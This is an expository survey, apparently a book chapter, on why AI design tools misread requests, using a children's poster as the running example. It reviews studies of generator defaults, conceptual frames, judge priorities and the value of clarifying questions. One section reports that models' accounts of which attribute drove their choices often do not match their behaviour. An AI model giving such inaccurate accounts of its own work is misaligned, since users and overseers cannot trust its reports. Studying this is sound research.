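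Teotia and colleagues also had access to one generator's training images. The more an attribute varied in those images, the more it tended to vary in the generator's defaults, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that defaults come partly from what was common in training, though it covers only one model. Making models larger or using newer methods doesn't always reduce variety. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), people compared five generators, and two of the newer ones, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, ranked as the most varied.

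Image generators also have default ways of drawing abstract words. In examples from *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 drew "marriage" and "freedom" three times each. Rings and hearts recurred in the marriage images, and the freedom images showed open arms or released birds. Another generator depicted each word differently. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports more generally that one generator's images for a prompt vary little, while images from different generators differ more. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) likewise found four open models easy to tell apart. A client who wants real alternatives may therefore learn more from a second generator than from ten more images from the first.

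She may also misjudge how varied a set of drafts is. Albuquerque and colleagues had expert annotators decide which of two sets of four images was more diverse. They were right 30% of the time when nobody told them which attribute to look at, and 82.5% of the time when the instructions named it. Four posters with different animals and colours could look varied even though all four are full of text.

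Developers can push generators towards more variety, but *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that such methods often produce implausible pictures for prompts about a particular history or culture. More variety would also give the generator no information about what this client wants.

### Comparing what words mean to people and models

A model might choose differently from the client because it treats the words of her request differently than people in general do. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had twenty Mandarin speakers and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate the same 766 words with the same instructions. They rated the words on ten dimensions, including time, movement, emotion, animacy (how much a word has to do with living things) and socialness. The larger models generally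 matched people better, but not significantly better on emotion or animacy.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether these ratings helped explain the link between a speaker's brain activity and that of listeners. They recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories, and later of 22 people listening to them. They used the ratings to estimate which part of the speaker's activity went with each dimension of meaning, then used that part to predict the listeners' activity. Overall, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' activity as well as the human ratings did, but the patterns behind the predictions differed, most of all for animacy, emotion and socialness. The model and human patterns overlapped least for emotion, and larger models did no better on it.

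All five models are old, and the raters saw each word on its own, whereas a request has a context. Still, the weakness matters for requests like the client's, because much of what makes a poster appeal to a child is emotional.

In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared how words were used on the discussion site Reddit and on Moltbook, a similar site where AI agents write the posts, over two weeks in early 2026. For each of five topics, they picked 15 words and represented every use of a word, with its surrounding text, as a point in a space of meanings. They then measured the distance between each word's average point on Reddit and its average point on Moltbook.

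| Community | Distance between average uses |
|---|---|
| Emotional support | 0.345 |
| Philosophy | 0.236 |
| Technology | 0.169 |
| Consciousness | 0.077 |
| Trading | 0.076 |

The gap was again largest for emotional talk, which included words such as "grief" and "relationship". In that community the agents also used the words more uniformly than people did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the gap for consciousness may have been small because training text contains so much philosophy of mind.

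This method can't fully separate a word's meaning from the topic being discussed. A Reddit user writing about grief may have lost a parent, while an agent may be writing about a deleted memory file, and that difference in topic would increase the distance even if both understood the word the same way. The people who run the agents also write their instructions and may write some of the posts, but the data don't show which ones.

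### Whether the model is the odd one out

People can disagree with each other about beauty more than they disagree with a language model. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) took existing human ratings of 347 images, from a study with more than 500 participants, and put the same questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, one person's rating of an image was further from another person's than from any of the models'.

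This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always gave the average rating would also do well on this test. Suppose people's ratings of an image vary independently around an average with variance *σ*², and a model's rating is a distance *b* from that average. The expected squared difference is 2*σ*² between two people and *σ*² + *b*² between a person and the model. The model is therefore closer to a person than another person is whenever *b* is smaller than *σ*, meaning its rating is nearer the average than people's ratings typically are. The models' combined ratings met that condition, even though they were about 1.3 to 1.4 points too high on a nine-point scale.

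People and models also gave fairly similar answers about which emotions go with beauty, but not about which bodily sensations do. People tended to report more sensation in the upper abdomen for images they found more beautiful. Most of the models' answers lacked this link and instead associated beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet. Since the models have no bodies, their answers reflect how they complete a questionnaire about bodies. The emotional and bodily findings therefore show a difference between people in general and models, even though the models came close to the average beauty rating.

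The client's trouble with her poster can be split in the same way:

client − model = (client − people in general) + (people in general − model)

Hong et al. and Goyal et al. mainly studied the second part, which better training could reduce, for instance by teaching a model more about how people use emotional words. The first part exists because people differ from one another, as the earlier studies of animal concepts showed, and it would remain even if the model matched the average person exactly. If most people would also draw cartoons for a five-year-old, training a model on more people's preferences could make cartoons even more likely, and only information about this client would help.

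A randomly chosen human designer would often miss her intention too. But ten designers would probably give her several different ideas, while ten attempts by one model might all produce much the same poster.

### Whether a model has concepts at all

Some researchers would object to the comparison because they doubt that a language model has concepts that could differ from the client's. Schröder and colleagues argue that models learn from sequences of tokens, so we should expect them to handle a new text well if it resembles familiar text, but not if it only has a familiar meaning.

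The test used 30 moral scenarios and reworded versions that changed only a few words but much of the meaning. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the reworded version changes to "to shave him". Each of 374 people rated either the original set or the reworded set on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4. Their average rating for the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48 with the rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the scenarios, the rewording shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur, a model trained on about ten million answers from psychology experiments, shifted by 1.25.

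These results show that a close match on familiar questions can hide large differences on slightly altered ones. They don't show that models in general ignore meaning, since Centaur and the model it was built from responded to the changes much more than GPT-4o-mini did. All four models in the study are also far behind current ones, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer related mistakes, such as confusing a word with its opposite.

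This reflects an older disagreement about where meaning comes from. On the embodied view, which is close to Barsalou's, people's concepts depend on seeing, moving and dealing with others, so a system that learns from text can acquire them only in part. On the other view, much of a word's meaning can be learned from the words that tend to appear around it. The study by Hong and colleagues partly supports both views. The models reproduced a good part of the human structure without a human body or social life, but they differed most from people on matters that people know from living among others. However, the embodied view would most directly predict gaps in perception and movement, and those were not the largest.

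Whether a language model has a concept depends largely on what counts as having one. If it means using a word appropriately in new situations, tests like the one with the beard can show whether a model has the concept, and the results may change as models improve. If a concept has to come from experience, a model could pass every such test and still lack it. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question, because its account of how it read a request may not describe what produced the result.

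The system gave the client a crowded poster by making choices she would have made differently, whether it relied on a concept of what children like or on regularities in text. The sceptics' experiment raises a practical concern about her next request. If a model responds more to the overall wording of a request than to its meaning, she could change the one word that matters and get almost the same poster back.

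## The attributes, values, constraints and priorities on which readings differ

A client who dislikes her poster may not know which part of her request to change. If she finds it "too childish", the problem could be the colours, the lettering, the pictures, the amount of text or the whole idea of what a children's poster is. Subramonyam and colleagues therefore divide each side's interpretation into parts, so that the two sides can look for where they differ.

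### The parts of a frame

They call one party's interpretation of a task a situated conceptual frame and write it as

*F*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*A*<sub>*k*</sub>, *V*<sub>*k*</sub>, *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, *R*<sub>*k*</sub>, *C*<sub>*k*</sub>, *O*<sub>*k*</sub>, *W*<sub>*k*</sub>, *CF*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The letter *k* stands for the party, either the client or the AI system. In the client's frame, *A* is the set of attributes that matter for this poster, such as the amount of text, the shapes, the colours and the typography. *V* is the set of values each attribute could take, so the amount of text might range from a single line to a full page. The lowercase *v* is the value she prefers, such as a single line. *R* is the set of relations between the parts, for example that larger lettering leaves room for fewer words.

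*C* contains the constraints, the conditions any acceptable poster must meet, such as getting the science right. *O* stands for optimisation criteria, the ways she wants the poster to improve. She might want it to be as quick to take in as possible. *W* gives the weight, or importance, of each consideration. *CF* stands for conceptual fields, the broader framing, such as thinking of the poster as something a children's museum would hang.

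An attribute can have a frame of its own. Typography, for instance, divides into font family, weight, size, spacing and colour. The idea goes back to Barsalou (1992), whose frames Petersen (2007) calls "recursive attribute-value structures". AI researchers had used frames since the 1970s, but those frames typically held fairly stable knowledge, with slots and default values that a programmer chose beforehand. A situated frame covers one task, and the person or system may revise it during that task.

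### Seven ways to differ

Two frames can differ in seven respects, because the framework counts possible and preferred values together.

| Difference | The client | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (Δ<sub>*A*</sub>) | The amount of text matters | The amount of text plays no part |
| Values (Δ<sub>*V*</sub>) | Lettering should be plain and heavy | Lettering should be rounded and bouncy |
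| Relations (Δ<sub>*R*</sub>) | Larger lettering means fewer words | Larger lettering means smaller pictures |
| Constraints (Δ<sub>*C*</sub>) | Planets must look like planets | Planets may have smiling faces |
| Optimisation criteria (Δ<sub>*O*</sub>) | The quicker to take in, the better | The more to look at, the better |
| Weights (Δ<sub>*W*</sub>) | Readability counts more than novelty | Novelty counts more than readability |
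| Broader framing (Δ<sub>*CF*</sub>) | A children's museum poster | A birthday invitation |

Counting possible and preferred values together can hide a difference between two people. In an example from Subramonyam and colleagues, one person thinks a reasonable price for lunch is $8 to $12, and another thinks it is $5 to $30. Both might happily pay $10, and they would notice the difference only when one of them booked a table at a $25 restaurant.

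Some of the categories are also hard to tell apart. The framework's example for optimisation criteria, "Prioritize readability over novelty", looks like the same kind of instruction as its example for weights, "Accessibility should count more than aesthetics". Attributes and weights overlap too, since a system that ignores the amount of text and one that gives it a weight of zero will produce the same poster. The distinction could still affect what the client does next. If the system ignored the amount of text, she needs to mention it, and if the system considered it but gave it little weight, she needs to say that it is important. But she can't tell which happened just by looking at the poster.

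### How one change affects the rest

The parts of a frame depend on one another, so changing one often means changing others. When a designer switches the lettering from formal to playful, the right font weight, spacing, pictures and layout may change too. Suppose the new rounded letters are 20% wider, so a paragraph that took ten lines now needs twelve. To make room for the extra two lines, the designer can shrink the letters, which makes them harder to read from across the room, or shrink the pictures, or cut some words.

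The choice of what to cut or shrink to fit larger lettering depends on how the poster's attributes are related and which take priority. The client would cut words, because she associates larger lettering with less text. A system that keeps all the words would probably shrink something else. So the two could agree completely that the lettering should be playful and still end up with very different posters.

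Changes to the broader framing tend to affect the most attributes. If the client says she was thinking of a museum poster and not a birthday invitation, that one remark may change the colours, the amount of text and the style of the pictures. This can save her a long list of corrections, but it can also undo things she liked.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why it matters which difference the client tackles first. Suppose she cares about four things, with these weights: little text 0.4, bold shapes 0.3, bright colour 0.2 and no cartoons 0.1. Let *m*<sub>*a*</sub> be 1 if the poster fails on item *a* and 0 if it matches what she wants. The weighted mismatch is then

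*D* = Σ *w*<sub>*a*</sub> · *m*<sub>*a*</sub>

The system's first poster matches only on colour.

| Poster | What is still wrong | Weighted mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Text, shapes, cartoons | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| First version without the cartoons | Text, shapes | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| First version with little text | Shapes, cartoons | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

She probably notices the cartoons first, and asking the system to remove them is easy. But removing them fixes only an eighth of the problem, while cutting the text fixes half.

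A vague complaint could make things worse. If she asks for something "less childish", the system might remove the cartoons and also mute the colours, which were right. The mismatch would then rise to 0.9. The system can also improve the result by doing more than she asked. If it fills the space left by the text with a few bold shapes, the mismatch drops to 0.1.

The sum is much simpler than the frame because it treats the four items as independent and each as simply right or wrong, and it assumes that the client knows her weights. Another client with the same four wishes might hate cartoons and hardly mind the text, and she would be right to start with the cartoons.

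### When the remaining differences don't matter

The client and the system can have different frames as long as both lead to a poster she is happy with. She may associate the poster with a museum she visited as a child, while the system's frame links it to toy packaging. Subramonyam and colleagues call this task-sufficient alignment, meaning that the two parties agree on everything that affects the task, even if they differ elsewhere. The idea is close to Clark and Brennan's view that people seek enough understanding for their current purposes, but applies that view to the concepts behind the work.

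The number of differences is a poor guide to whether alignment is sufficient, because a small disagreement about a safety or accessibility requirement can matter more than a dozen differences of taste. Suppose the camp insists that any child pictured doing an experiment wears goggles. If goggles were included in the weighted sum with a weight of 0.05, a poster that failed only on goggles would score 0.05, which is almost perfect. Yet the camp could not hang that poster, although it could hang one with dull colours and no bold shapes, which would score far worse.

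This is why the frame keeps constraints separate from weights. One simple rule would be to accept a poster only if it meets every constraint and its weighted mismatch is below some tolerance *ε*:

*c*(*y*) = 1 for every *c* in *C*, and *D*(*y*) ≤ *ε*

The framework offers no such rule. It mentions a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 for body text, which compares the brightness of the letters with that of the background. Pale yellow letters on white may satisfy a request for bright colours but would fail this condition, and the poster's other qualities could not make up for that.

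How much agreement is sufficient can change during the work. The client and the system can ignore a disagreement about the exact shade of blue while they are settling the general direction, but not when the file goes to the printer. Agreement that is sufficient for one task may also be insufficient for the next. Both might favour little text on the poster, she because a child must read it from a distance and the system because pictures need the room. Her reason would not apply to a leaflet that a parent reads aloud, so they could then disagree about how much text to include. Task-sufficient alignment is difficult to use as a practical standard because people often find out which differences mattered only after seeing the result.

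### Where the framework comes from

Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from published research, conceptual modelling and an analysis of existing interfaces. The first and last authors spent more than 200 hours discussing it face to face, and all three met weekly. They tried different ways of dividing a frame and compared them with problems that other researchers had reported in AI tools. They revised a category when it lumped different problems together, failed to describe a plausible correction or made a distinction that didn't seem useful for design.

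This process can produce a useful vocabulary, but it can't show that the seven differences are the right ones. The examples can't show this either. In one, teachers used an AI tool to write quiz questions from textbook passages, and some questions were poor because it was "hard for the AI to identify what to focus on". Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the tool may have selected material by features such as how often a name appeared, while teachers cared about causes and central claims. That is plausible, but the tool may just have been bad at writing questions. Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they infer in such cases may not be what went wrong.

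Their summary of the psychological evidence cites correlations from Barsalou as measures of agreement between people on which attributes are relevant to a concept, but the figures appear to come from his typicality ratings. Bellezza's property lists are more direct evidence and would support the argument better, since people agreed even less on them.

The framework's most serious gap is that it provides no way to measure the differences it names. Its Δ symbols only label places where two frames can diverge. Other researchers have measured some of the same things separately.

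### Estimating priorities from choices

The choices people and models make between options partly reveal how they weigh attributes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same query. Each judge picked the better answer and, in separate questions, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the judges split eight to eleven over two answers about home workouts, yet all nineteen found the second answer more specific.

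That figure leaves out two judges whose answers depended heavily on which response came first. It also counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which probably raises agreement by excluding doubtful cases. With all 21 judges included, the figure was 83.6%.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge. They modelled the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 as

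P(answer 1) = *σ*(*b* + Σ *w*<sub>*a*</sub> · *d*<sub>*a*</sub>)

Here *d*<sub>*a*</sub> records which answer has more of attribute *a*, *w*<sub>*a*</sub> is the weight of that attribute, *b* is the judge's general leaning towards the first answer, and *σ* turns the total into a probability. When the researchers split a judge's choices in two and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of weights were very similar, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. These weights differed about as much when the researchers used the same attribute judgements for everyone, so the judges seem to have different priorities.

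People showed a similar pattern in a much smaller test. Seven raters judged 21 cases on which the models had disagreed. They agreed with one another on 57.6% of the overall choices and 92.8% of the attribute comparisons.

Although the averages are high, judges still disagreed about some attributes. When they picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, and this was one of the attributes that most affected their choices. Judges can also agree on which answer has more of an attribute but disagree on whether more is better. Longer answers, for example, tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. A fitted weight therefore combines an attribute's importance with the preferred direction, although the framework lists these as two separate differences.

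If priorities explain much of the disagreement, changing only the weights should bring a judge closer to a given standard. Cao and colleagues tested this by learning new weights from examples labelled with the preferred answer, without changing the attribute judgements. Average agreement with the labels on new examples rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Excluding one dataset, where differences in style made the labels unusually easy to predict, the gain was about four percentage points. Most of the disagreement remained. Some of it may come from the attribute judgements, and some from trade-offs that a simple sum can't express.

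*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) also found that models were weaker on trade-offs. It compared people and models in conjoint experiments, where participants choose between profiles that differ in several attributes at once. The models came fairly close to how often people chose each attribute on its own, but they reproduced the combinations people chose and the choices of individuals less consistently. For example, a model could match the average preference for highly skilled candidates but miss how people weigh skill against country of origin. Similarly, a system might correctly predict that clients like both large pictures and short texts, but not which of the two a particular client would give up.

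### Which attributes come to mind

Cao and colleagues gave their judges a list of attributes, so the study could not show whether the judges would have thought of them unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing the properties that people and language models produce for abstract concepts. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties about emotions and inner states. The paper sorts the properties into types and checks whether people and models used each type for the same concepts. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, while the estimated ceiling for people was about 0.97.

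The ceiling probably compares group averages, since individuals agree much less than that when they list properties. It is therefore a fair standard for how well a model matches people in general, but not one particular client. Still, the gap is large, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Together, the two studies suggest that parties may agree well on attributes pointed out to them but differ a good deal in which ones they think of themselves. If this holds for design requests, the client could gain more by mentioning the amount of text at all than by specifying exactly how much she wants.

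### Asking a model for its own priorities

A client could also ask the system what it gave most weight to, but a model's account of its own reading may not describe what produced the poster.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often such answers match a model's behaviour. They gave four families of fairly small models a series of choices between two options with four attributes each. For a drug, these were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, meaning how reliably patients take it. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated how much weight it gave each attribute, and correctly predicted 80.4% of its new choices. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the models named the one with the largest estimated contribution only 61.0% of the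 time.

When the top two attributes contributed almost equally, the model named an attribute other than the top one in 42.0% of cases, compared with 11.0% when one attribute clearly contributed most. To see which account was better, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute inferred from the model's behaviour differed from the one it named, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The models' answers were not arbitrary, however. When the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of a label's border, the models almost never named it.

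Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that training can improve these reports. They assigned random weights to 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on the resulting choices without showing them the weights. The weights that the models then reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those they used. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, and the improvement carried over to decisions for which the researchers had not taught the models any weights. People's own accounts are imperfect too, and the best result that the paper cites for them is about 0.80.

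A model may not have a single set of weights to report, at least when it estimates what someone else wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examines numerical judgements such as how much a person would pay for an item. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that $20 would make up for getting the second instead of the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent for one set of preferences to describe them. Any weights a system displayed for the client's poster might therefore depend partly on how the software had prompted the model.

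### Concepts in general and concepts for one task

Most earlier research on differences between human and machine concepts was about concepts in general. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values, here in the sense of what people care about. They give the example of a child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount. An adult and this child will struggle to agree on a fair division of the juice, even if both want to be fair. Similarly, an image classifier learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf".

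The proposed standard is what one person could reasonably expect another to understand. For the word "apple", researchers could find out when children learn to recognise, hold and taste apples, and how many adults think first of a red one. They could then expect at least the same understanding from a machine. The aim is for conversation with AI systems to be "functionally equivalent" to conversation between people.

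A system could meet this standard and still draw the cartoons, as the human designer did even though he knows what posters and five-year-olds are. Subramonyam and colleagues are concerned with this remaining difference, which depends on the client, the camp and the hallway, and which developers can't settle in advance. Still, sharing general concepts leaves less to explain. A client can quickly explain what she means by "appealing" to someone who already knows what children can read, but not to a system that confuses wolves with snow. Rane and colleagues also recognise that people adjust their concepts in conversation, as when someone thinking of a red apple learns that the other person means a green one, and they want AI systems to be able to do the same.

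An earlier paper by some of the same researchers does offer a measure. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Alice wants coffee and would rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she believes the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food. A better observer works out her preferences *R* and her picture of the town *T̃* together from the path *ζ* she takes:

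P(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) · P(*R*, *T̃*)

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring her picture of the town:

loss ≤ *γ* · *R*<sub>max</sub> · *d* / (1 − *γ*)²

In this formula, *d* is the largest difference between what her picture and the true map predict for any single step, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the largest reward, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much future rewards count. The limit is 2 · *R*<sub>max</sub> · *d* when *γ* is 0.5 and 90 · *R*<sub>max</sub> · *d* when *γ* is 0.9. A small misunderstanding can therefore lead to a large loss in a task with long-term consequences, though the actual loss may be much smaller than the limit.

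In simulations on simple grids, when a walker didn't know about the shortcuts, the observer that ignored the walker's beliefs about the map was confidently wrong about which goal the walker preferred. The observer that also considered those beliefs got it right. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the second observer's. A system that watches what a client accepts could make the first observer's mistake. If she keeps every line of text because she believes the camp requires it, the system might conclude that she likes crowded posters.

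This measure works because a grid has a fixed list of positions and moves, so the difference between two pictures of it is a number. Nobody has a comparable list for what makes a poster appealing. The mathematics also separates how Alice sees the town from what she wants, whereas a frame includes priorities in the concept. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) makes a related distinction between people who reach different judgements and people who represent the subject differently. By that standard, a client and a system that see the same qualities in a poster but weigh them differently may share a concept and differ only in what they want. The client would get the wrong poster either way.

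## Deciding whether to ask and which question to ask

The system might have avoided the crowded poster by asking the client one question before it drew anything. It would have had to notice that her request didn't say how much text to include, decide that this gap was worth a question, and word the question so that her answer filled the gap. A system can do one of these without the others. If it asks "Can you tell me more?", it has noticed that something is missing, but the client may just repeat that the poster is for five-year-olds.

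### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models that notice a question is ambiguous also ask about it. The study used 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models answered the questions in one task and, in a separate task, judged whether each question was ambiguous.

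Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. But when they had to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of those questions, and seven asked on fewer than 1%. The table gives the results for six models when they received no supporting documents.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
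|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. That knowledge looks weaker given that GPT-4o called most questions ambiguous, including 65.4% of the versions that annotators had rewritten to have a single meaning. So these models were poor at noticing ambiguity as well as reluctant to ask about it. If a developer made GPT-4o ask whenever it judged a question ambiguous, users would face many pointless questions.

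Compared with people, nearly all the models also attributed ambiguity too often to several people or things sharing a name, and too rarely to scope. A question has a scope problem when it doesn't specify the level of detail. For example, someone could answer "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" with a continent or a single battle. The poster request is more like a scope problem than a shared-name problem.

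Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask because of how developers train them. If raters prefer responses that look helpful straight away, training rewards a model for answering and not for revealing doubt. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their set-up may also have lowered the rates, since they instructed the models to answer in the answering task. And a response that covered both readings, such as one naming the actress in each version of *Annie*, would have counted as a plain answer, although it shows the user the ambiguity.

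Most of the models asked even less often when they were given supporting documents. With Wikipedia passages to read, Claude Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and GPT-4o's from 0.5% to zero. Su and Cardie think the models treat a passage as a sign that the question has an answer. A client who attaches a long brief might get fewer questions for the same reason, even if the brief leaves out how much text she wants.

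All ten models are well behind today's best, and the paper labels its two Claude models version 3.5 in most places but 4.5 in one table. So the rates are a poor guide to how often current assistants ask, especially about design work.

### What a question is worth

Asking less often isn't always a fault, because some gaps don't justify a question. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after learning something than by choosing now. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to requests for images, and *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a cost for each question. Together they give

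net value = E<sub>*o*</sub>[ max<sub>*y*</sub> E(*U*(*y*) | *o*) ] − max<sub>*y*</sub> E(*U*(*y*)) − *c*

Here *y* is a possible result, *U*(*y*) is how good it is for the user, *o* is the answer to the question and *c* is the penalty for asking. E means an average weighted by probability. The first term is the best result the system can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The second is the best it can expect if it acts now. The system asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a net value above zero.

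Suppose the system thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the client wants cartoons and a 0.4 chance that she wants a few bold shapes. A poster that matches her wish has a utility of 1, and one that misses has 0.3, since she can still use parts of it. Drawing cartoons now has an expected utility of

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

Drawing bold shapes would give only 0.58, so 0.72 is the best the system can do without asking. If she always answers correctly, it will always draw the right poster and get 1.0. The question is then worth 0.28 before subtracting the penalty for asking.

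Now suppose that her answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because she misunderstands the question. The system should still follow it. If she answers "bold shapes", for example, the chance that she wants them rises from 40% to about 73%. By following her answer, the system gets

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86

and the question is worth 0.14. If the answer were right only 60% of the time, the question would be worth nothing, because the system could do equally well by drawing cartoons without asking.

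The value also depends on what happens after a wrong guess. The next table keeps the chances at 0.6 and 0.4 and assumes a perfect answer, but varies the utility of a wrong guess.

| Task | Utility of a miss | Acting now | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rough sketch that the client can correct in seconds | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| A finished poster | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A payment that is hard to get back | −1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

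If the penalty for asking a question is 0.05, the system should draw the sketch without asking, but ask before finishing the poster or paying anyone. It is equally unsure what the user wants in all three cases, so if it asked whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, it would treat them all the same way.

Such a rule can also pick the wrong question. If the client might want any of ten equally likely shades of blue, asking which one removes about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, while asking whether she wants cartoons or bold shapes removes only about 1 bit. But if the wrong shade lowers utility by just 0.01, asking about the shade raises expected utility by only 0.009.

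*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested REVOIR, a system in which a language model reasons about the value of each question before asking it. The tests used ambiguous factual questions and household tasks that users preferred to have done in particular ways. REVOIR did better than methods that picked the most informative question, and it asked fewer questions. On the household tasks, without extra training, it satisfied users' preferences 13% to 15% better than a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked a fifth as many. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR determined that asking was not always efficient, which is consistent with the row for the rough sketch.

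People may make a similar trade-off. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret, a measure of how much worse an action may turn out than the best one available, to model how people choose between acting and asking. In the poster example, drawing cartoons has a 0.4 chance of falling 0.7 short of the right poster, so its expected regret is 0.28, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

### Choosing among several questions

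The client's request leaves more than one detail open, and she won't want to answer a question about each. Pranav and colleagues score a result by the share of wanted details it contains, weighted by importance. On this measure, the value of a reliable answer about one detail is its importance times the chance that the system would otherwise get it wrong. The values below use the weights given earlier for the client's four wishes and invented chances of error.

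| What the system could ask about | Weight | Chance of a wrong guess | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Bold shapes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Cartoons | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Bright colour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the system should ask about the text and the shapes and guess the rest. It should ask about the text first, in case she loses patience after one question.

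Judging each question on its own can miss the value of a good opening question. Pranav and colleagues point out that an answer sometimes helps mainly by making a later question useful. For example, asking a client where a poster will hang may not settle any details. But if the client says it will hang at the end of a hallway, the system can ask whether children need to read it from the other end, and the answer to that could settle several.

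The calculation also depends on the system's probabilities. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proves that a robot with one chance to ask should do so exactly when the answer reduces the expected cost of its decision by more than the cost of asking. The proof assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose the poster system assigns cartoons a probability of 95% when the correct figure is 60%. It will value the question at 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, which is less than the cost of 0.05, and draw the cartoons without asking. With the correct probability, it would value the question at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and ask.

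The uniform defaults that researchers have measured in language models could easily cause this kind of overconfidence. One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to give it the same request several times and see how much the responses differ. A model that draws cartoons ten times out of ten would look certain by this test, even if many clients want something else.

A worse error is to leave out the right reading. If the system doesn't include a reading about the amount of text, its calculation won't lead it to ask about text. Even a system that applies the formula perfectly can compare only the readings and questions it has come up with.

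### What asking costs

The cost *c* stands for several things that a single number describes badly. A question interrupts the client, who has to read it, understand it and reply. The delay also depends on when the agent asks. If an agent works on its own for hours and stops at midnight to ask about a typeface, it may lose the whole night waiting for an answer that the client could have given in a few seconds while she was still at her desk.

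People also differ in how many questions they will answer, and the system usually doesn't know a given person's limit. Pranav and colleagues therefore trained their assistant with users simulated by language models, some of which stopped answering after too many questions. They also describe a design tool, A-MPQC, that switches between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions depending on whether the user has been answering or rejecting them. A yes-or-no question takes less effort to answer, but it works only if the system has already guessed what the choice is about.

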